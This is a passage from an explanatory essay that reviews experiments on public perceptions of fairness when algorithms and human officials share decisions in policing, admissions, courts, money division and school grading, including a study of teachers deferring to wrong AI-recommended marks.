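In the previous section, people judged someone who had acted in a particular case. But the public often knows only the procedure, for example that an algorithm scores school applicants and that the admissions board can depart from its scores. Several teams have therefore studied how fair people find such procedures when they don't know the outcome of any case.

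People mostly think a procedure is fairer when an official can depart from the algorithm, and in court cases even a brief review by a judge may satisfy them. Whether the decisions become fairer depends on how officials use that freedom. In an experiment with Greek teachers, many did not fully correct a plainly wrong mark. When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it even less if they believed an AI had given it.

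### Four ways to divide the work

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans about three kinds of public decision: police choosing areas of a city in which to search everyone for weapons, a school board admitting students, and an immigration officer deciding where refugees should live. These decisions rest on predictions about where assaults will happen, which students will graduate, and where refugees will find work.

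Every participant read about all three decisions, with the same level of human involvement in each. In the first version, an official analyses the case and decides without an algorithm. In the high-involvement version, an algorithm also assesses the case, but the official always does a full analysis before deciding. In the low-involvement version, the decision usually rests on the algorithm alone, but the official sometimes analyses the case and can depart from the algorithm. In the last version, the algorithm decides and nobody can override it.

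Participants rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7, and how accurate they thought its predictions would be. The averages were as follows.

| Who decides | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Fairness, all three | Accuracy, all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Algorithm and official, high involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
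| Algorithm and official, low involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 4.83 |

All the average fairness ratings are above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole didn't consider even the fully automated procedure unfair.

The official can override the algorithm in both the low-involvement and high-involvement versions. Fairness ratings rose by 0.20 points from the algorithm alone to low involvement, and by another 0.36 from low to high involvement. Participants therefore seem to have cared more about whether the official studied the case than about whether the official was allowed to disagree. However, the 0.20 points don't measure the value of the right to override alone, because the official in the low-involvement version also analyses some cases. Borrowers in the Netspar lending game and mock jurors judging radiologists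 may also have rewarded effort.

Participants rated a police officer working alone no higher than an algorithm working alone, so they didn't simply prefer people to machines. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020 had damaged trust in the police. The rating rose by half a point when the officer used an algorithm and also analysed the case, perhaps because participants wanted the officer and the algorithm to check each other. For school admissions, adding an algorithm to a full human analysis made no detectable difference. The members of a board may already check each other, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

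### What beliefs about accuracy explain

People seem to like high human involvement largely because they expect it to produce more accurate predictions. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for accuracy ratings, much of its lead over the official working alone disappeared.

Perceived accuracy doesn't explain the dislike of full automation. Participants thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the official but rated its decisions 0.25 points less fair, and adjusting for perceived accuracy hardly changed that gap. They also thought the low-involvement procedure was at least as accurate as the official alone, but no fairer.

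Participants rated accuracy immediately after fairness, so some may have rated a procedure as accurate because they had just rated it as fair. This would exaggerate how much perceived accuracy explains, which makes it even harder to attribute the dislike of full automation to doubts about the algorithm's predictions.

These beliefs may also be wrong. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that statistical models usually predict better than people. Bail judges and recruiters who overrode predictions mostly made them less accurate. An official's extra analysis can therefore reduce a procedure's accuracy even when it makes the procedure look more accurate.

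### When a brief review is enough

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider machine judges less fair than human judges, a difference known as the human–AI fairness gap. Giving people a hearing and making the machine's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap.

A later study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether giving a human judge the final say would close the gap. In it, 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, an algorithm, or a person who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers also varied how thoroughly the judge reviewed the case, according to NJB's notice for a seminar of the same title on the research.

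The mixed procedure closed the gap even when the judge did very little. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) likewise found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones and rated AI judges' decisions as less fair.

In the earlier Max Planck study, a procedure seemed fairer when an official's analysis was thorough than when it was occasional. The two results differ on the value of thoroughness, but both suggest that light human involvement can make a procedure seem about as fair as leaving the decision to a person. People may trust a judge, but not a police officer, to notice a serious problem even in a short review.

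Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. A court that wanted to appear fair could have a judge glance at each recommendation and approve nearly all of them. Telling the public how brief the reviews were might not prevent this, because the study's participants knew the reviews were brief and still thought the procedure was fair.

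Black liberals were less easily reassured. The judge's involvement closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among them.

### Paying for someone who can change the rule

Officials may also want to depart from an algorithm when a generally fair rule gives an unfair result in a particular case. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, tested whether people value the freedom to do so even when the algorithm makes no predictions.

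Workers in the laboratory spent eight minutes moving sliders to their midpoints, earning 10 cents for each one they placed correctly. The researchers doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair, then pooled the pair's earnings. If one worker placed 20 sliders, the other placed 5, and the first worker's earnings were doubled, the pool held the pay for 45 sliders. People could reasonably disagree about whether the first worker deserved the pay for the extra 20.

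Other participants, the deciders, had each voted for one of six rules for dividing the pool, such as equal shares or payment by merit. The computer picked one vote at random. Workers did not know which rule it had picked, but they could pay 10 cents to choose whether a computer or a decider would apply it. A computer would apply the rule unchanged, whereas a decider could look at the two workers' results and switch to another rule.

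Of the 60 workers, 55% paid for the decider, 18% paid for the computer and 27% expressed no preference. In a second experiment with 58 workers, deciders could still change the rule but lost their entire €10 payment if they did. Only 14% of workers chose the decider, 19% chose the computer and 67% had no preference. Workers apparently didn't care whether a person or a computer applied a fixed rule, but many wanted someone who could depart from it.

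The computer and the decider started from the same human-made rule, so workers had little reason to worry about the quality of the computer's decisions, but the experiment didn't measure whether they did. Jauernig and colleagues rely on earlier surveys for the broader claim that people can reject algorithms without doubting their quality. In one European survey, 64% of respondents chose a statement that algorithms might be objective but that they felt uneasy if computers made decisions about them.

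Workers may have wanted discretion, whether a person or a computer exercised it. They didn't know the rule, so it made sense to want someone to look at the results before applying it. The researchers didn't offer a computer that could also switch rules after seeing the results, which would have shown whether a human had to make that choice.

Deciders rarely changed the rule. Four of the 20 who could change it at no cost did so, as did one of the 15 who had to give up their pay to change it. All five switched back to the rule they had voted for before they knew anything about the workers. Some who kept the rule may have thought carefully about the case, but there is little sign that deciders showed the case-by-case mercy workers may have been hoping for.

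The prospect of mercy may also have affected how hard people worked. In the first experiment, workers whose pool a decider would divide placed 19 sliders on average, while those under the computer placed 28 (p = 0.03). No such difference appeared in the second experiment. Jauernig and colleagues suggest that low performers hoped for a lenient decider. Most workers had chosen who would divide their money, so the difference may reflect which workers chose the decider rather than any change in effort. If people did work less because they expected leniency, an employer known for overriding harsh recommendations might get less effort from employees.

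### Choosing the algorithm to divide the money

Another experiment on dividing money found the opposite preference. In Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2022), participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle from an intelligence test. The researchers then paired them, showed them what each had earned, and asked whether a person or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens.

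The person was an anonymous participant who was asked to be fair and received the same pay whatever they decided. The algorithm used a survey of 506 people on how they would divide such earnings. For example, if one participant had earned 100 tokens from counting and the other none, the algorithm left the tokens alone with 76% probability and split them equally with 22% probability, matching the survey answers.

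Participants chose the algorithm 63.3% of the time. Across the whole experiment, roughly 190 people each chose six times, with different partners. Even counting people rather than choices, the sample is large enough to make a majority for the algorithm fairly secure.

Chugunova and Luhan expected the algorithm to be more popular when a human decider might favour some participants over others. In some sessions, they therefore revealed whether each participant and the decider preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky. Psychologists have long used trivial shared tastes like this to create a sense of belonging to a group.

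Knowing everyone's taste in paintings made almost no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm. They chose it 63.9% of the time when they had this information. The figure was 63.4% when the decider's taste gave them reason to hope for favouritism and 64.6% when it gave them reason to fear it. The results therefore don't support the idea that people chose the algorithm because it couldn't favour anyone. However, a preference for Klee is a weak basis for favouritism, and people might react differently if the decider were their partner's friend.

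Participants considered the algorithm's decisions as fair as the human ones but were slightly less satisfied with them. They accepted divisions that followed a recognisable principle, even one they didn't share, but reacted badly to divisions that followed none, which the algorithm was more likely to produce. It could split one kind of earnings equally and leave another unchanged, because it drew on the answers of hundreds of people who disagreed.

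The evidence that bias matters is better in hiring, where gender is a more plausible basis for bias than a taste in paintings. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (2022), Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler let workers choose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide which of two workers to hire. Workers chose the manager more often, but more of them chose the algorithm when they knew that it ignored gender. They were therefore responding to possible bias in the algorithm rather than in the manager.

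### Why the preferences differ

The two money experiments probably disagree partly because their algorithms had different amounts of judgement built in. Jauernig's computer applied one unknown rule, chosen at random, so people who chose it gave up any chance of an exception. Chugunova and Luhan described an algorithm that drew on several hundred people's views of what was fair for the same three tasks, so people who chose it gave up only one stranger's opinion.

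The two experiments also differed in that Jauernig's workers could say they had no preference, while Chugunova and Luhan's participants had to choose. This can't explain the whole difference in results, because even if all 16 of Jauernig's workers with no preference had picked the computer, 33 of the 60 would still have chosen the decider.

People's expectations about their own earnings may matter as well. Jauernig's workers had to choose between a person and an algorithm before they had earned anything, whereas Chugunova and Luhan's participants knew what they and their partner had earned. Those who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm, perhaps because they thought a person would recognise that they deserved the money.

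Offering Jauernig's workers the survey-based algorithm would show whether they still preferred a person to decide. Neither experiment tested the arrangement many public bodies use, in which an algorithm proposes a decision and a person can change it. People who prefer the survey-based algorithm to a stranger might still want a stranger to correct the divisions that follow no principle.

### Explaining the AI to someone who lost

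An official who departs from an algorithm could also try to make the decision seem fairer by explaining it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested explanations in a related situation, a court ruling made with an AI's help. They asked 859 British adults to imagine that such a ruling had gone against them, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and others received no explanation.

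Explanations raised trust in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Participants' intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation.

These are large changes, but even participants who received an explanation leaned towards appealing. Few people would welcome losing a case, whoever decided it. The release doesn't report a comparison with rulings by a judge working alone, which would show how much of the participants' reluctance to accept the ruling had to do with AI.

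The researchers found that explanations raised trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. This figure depends on participants' own ratings, and someone who trusts a process may also be more likely to call it respectful. In the hiring experiment, however, details about how the algorithm worked didn't make workers more likely to choose it. People may appreciate an explanation after losing without wanting an algorithm to make the decision.

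The explanations in the Dublin study covered the AI, not a judge's reasons for departing from it, and the two kinds of explanation could have opposite effects. Suppose an AI recommends releasing a defendant because she has a steady job and has never missed a court date, and the judge detains her anyway. Explaining the AI's recommendation would give her lawyer two arguments for an appeal. To make the ruling seem fair, the judge would have to explain why those facts weren't enough.

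If explanations of the AI work because they show respect, a judge's reasons for an override might work at least as well, since they show that someone considered the individual case. If explanations of the AI work because they make it seem reliable, they would make it harder to accept a judge who overruled it. A study could distinguish between these possibilities by having the judge follow the AI in some versions and overrule it in others, and by explaining the AI, the judge's decision or both.

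Fewer appeals don't necessarily mean fairer rulings. Appeals are one way courts correct mistakes, and a reassuring explanation could discourage people from challenging a wrong decision as well as a right one. There is also little evidence from real cases. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them.

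### Teachers who let a wrong mark stand

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) measured whether officials correct an algorithm's mistakes, which surveys about fairness can't show. They gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work and a recommended mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that it came from an AI.

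A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out a fair mark. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the student deserved 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the student deserved 2. Teachers then gave their own mark.

The researchers defined the "grading fairness gap" as the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. The gap was 2 whether a teacher gave 6 to a student who deserved 8 or gave 4 to a student who deserved 2. Despite its name, it measures the error in one student's mark, so a larger gap doesn't mean that teachers treated girls, poor students or any other group worse.

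When the recommended mark was too low, the average gap was 1.39 points if teachers thought the mark came from a colleague and 1.59 if they thought it came from an AI, an increase of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for teachers' subjects, locations and other characteristics, the estimated increase was 0.30 points, or 22%. The true increase is probably between about 8% and 36%.

The AI label weakened teachers' resistance to marks that were too low, but it made no detectable difference when the mark was too high. In that case, the gap was about 1.9 points with a colleague's mark and 1.8 with an AI's. Both gaps were larger than those for marks that were too low, so teachers were generally more willing to leave a student with too many points than with too few.

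### Deference from people who distrust the AI

The teachers deferred even though they were, on average, reluctant to let an AI grade. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average willingness to do so was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. About three in four of the written comments with reservations concerned moral blind spots, such as an AI's inability to allow for a student's illness or learning difficulties. But teachers could correct the mark in this experiment without any such sensitivity, because they only had to notice that four out of five answers were right.

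Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks mainly to a belief that the AI was competent, but their results on this point don't fit together well. They report that teachers who rated the grader's ability more highly left a larger gap, and that the AI label widened the gap by raising these ratings. However, they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI, even when the mark was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify having agreed with it.

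Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology seemed to defer more to harsh AI marks. These differences are uncertain, but the results are no evidence that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

Each teacher reviewed one piece of work, and no real student's mark was at stake. They might take more care with their own students, or less after marking fifty scripts in an evening. Most real work also comes without a list of correct answers, which could make errors harder to spot.

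### Fairer in appearance and in fact

Suppose a school announces that an AI will suggest marks but teachers will check every piece of work and have the final say. People in the Max Planck study considered a very similar procedure the fairest. But if teachers behaved as they did in the Greek experiment, a student who deserved 8 and received 5 from the AI would end up with about 6.4. The student might find the procedure fair because a teacher checked the work, without knowing that the check corrected only about half of the error.

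The teachers still nearly halved the error, which would have been 3 points if they had left the AI's mark alone. The experiment had no group that graded without a recommendation, so it can't show whether the students would have been better off without the AI.

Because every recommended mark was wrong, teachers also had no chance to change a correct one. In a hypothetical example, an AI marks 100 pieces of work, getting 90 exactly right and giving the other 10 students 3 points too few. If teachers reduce each of those 10 errors to 1.59 points, total error falls by about 14 points. That benefit is lost if they also move the 90 correct marks by an average of 0.16 points. The more accurate the AI is, the fewer harmful changes it takes to make review worse than no review.

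Overrides can also be unfair to particular groups, which the grading gap doesn't measure. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research on judges who received an AI's advice. Black offenders received probation less often than similar White offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Ho, the researcher quoted there, suggests that judges should pause and reconsider when they depart from the AI's advice. That might help where bias affects overrides, but the Greek teachers needed to depart further from the recommended mark, and a rule that made them hesitate could have left more students with marks that were too low.
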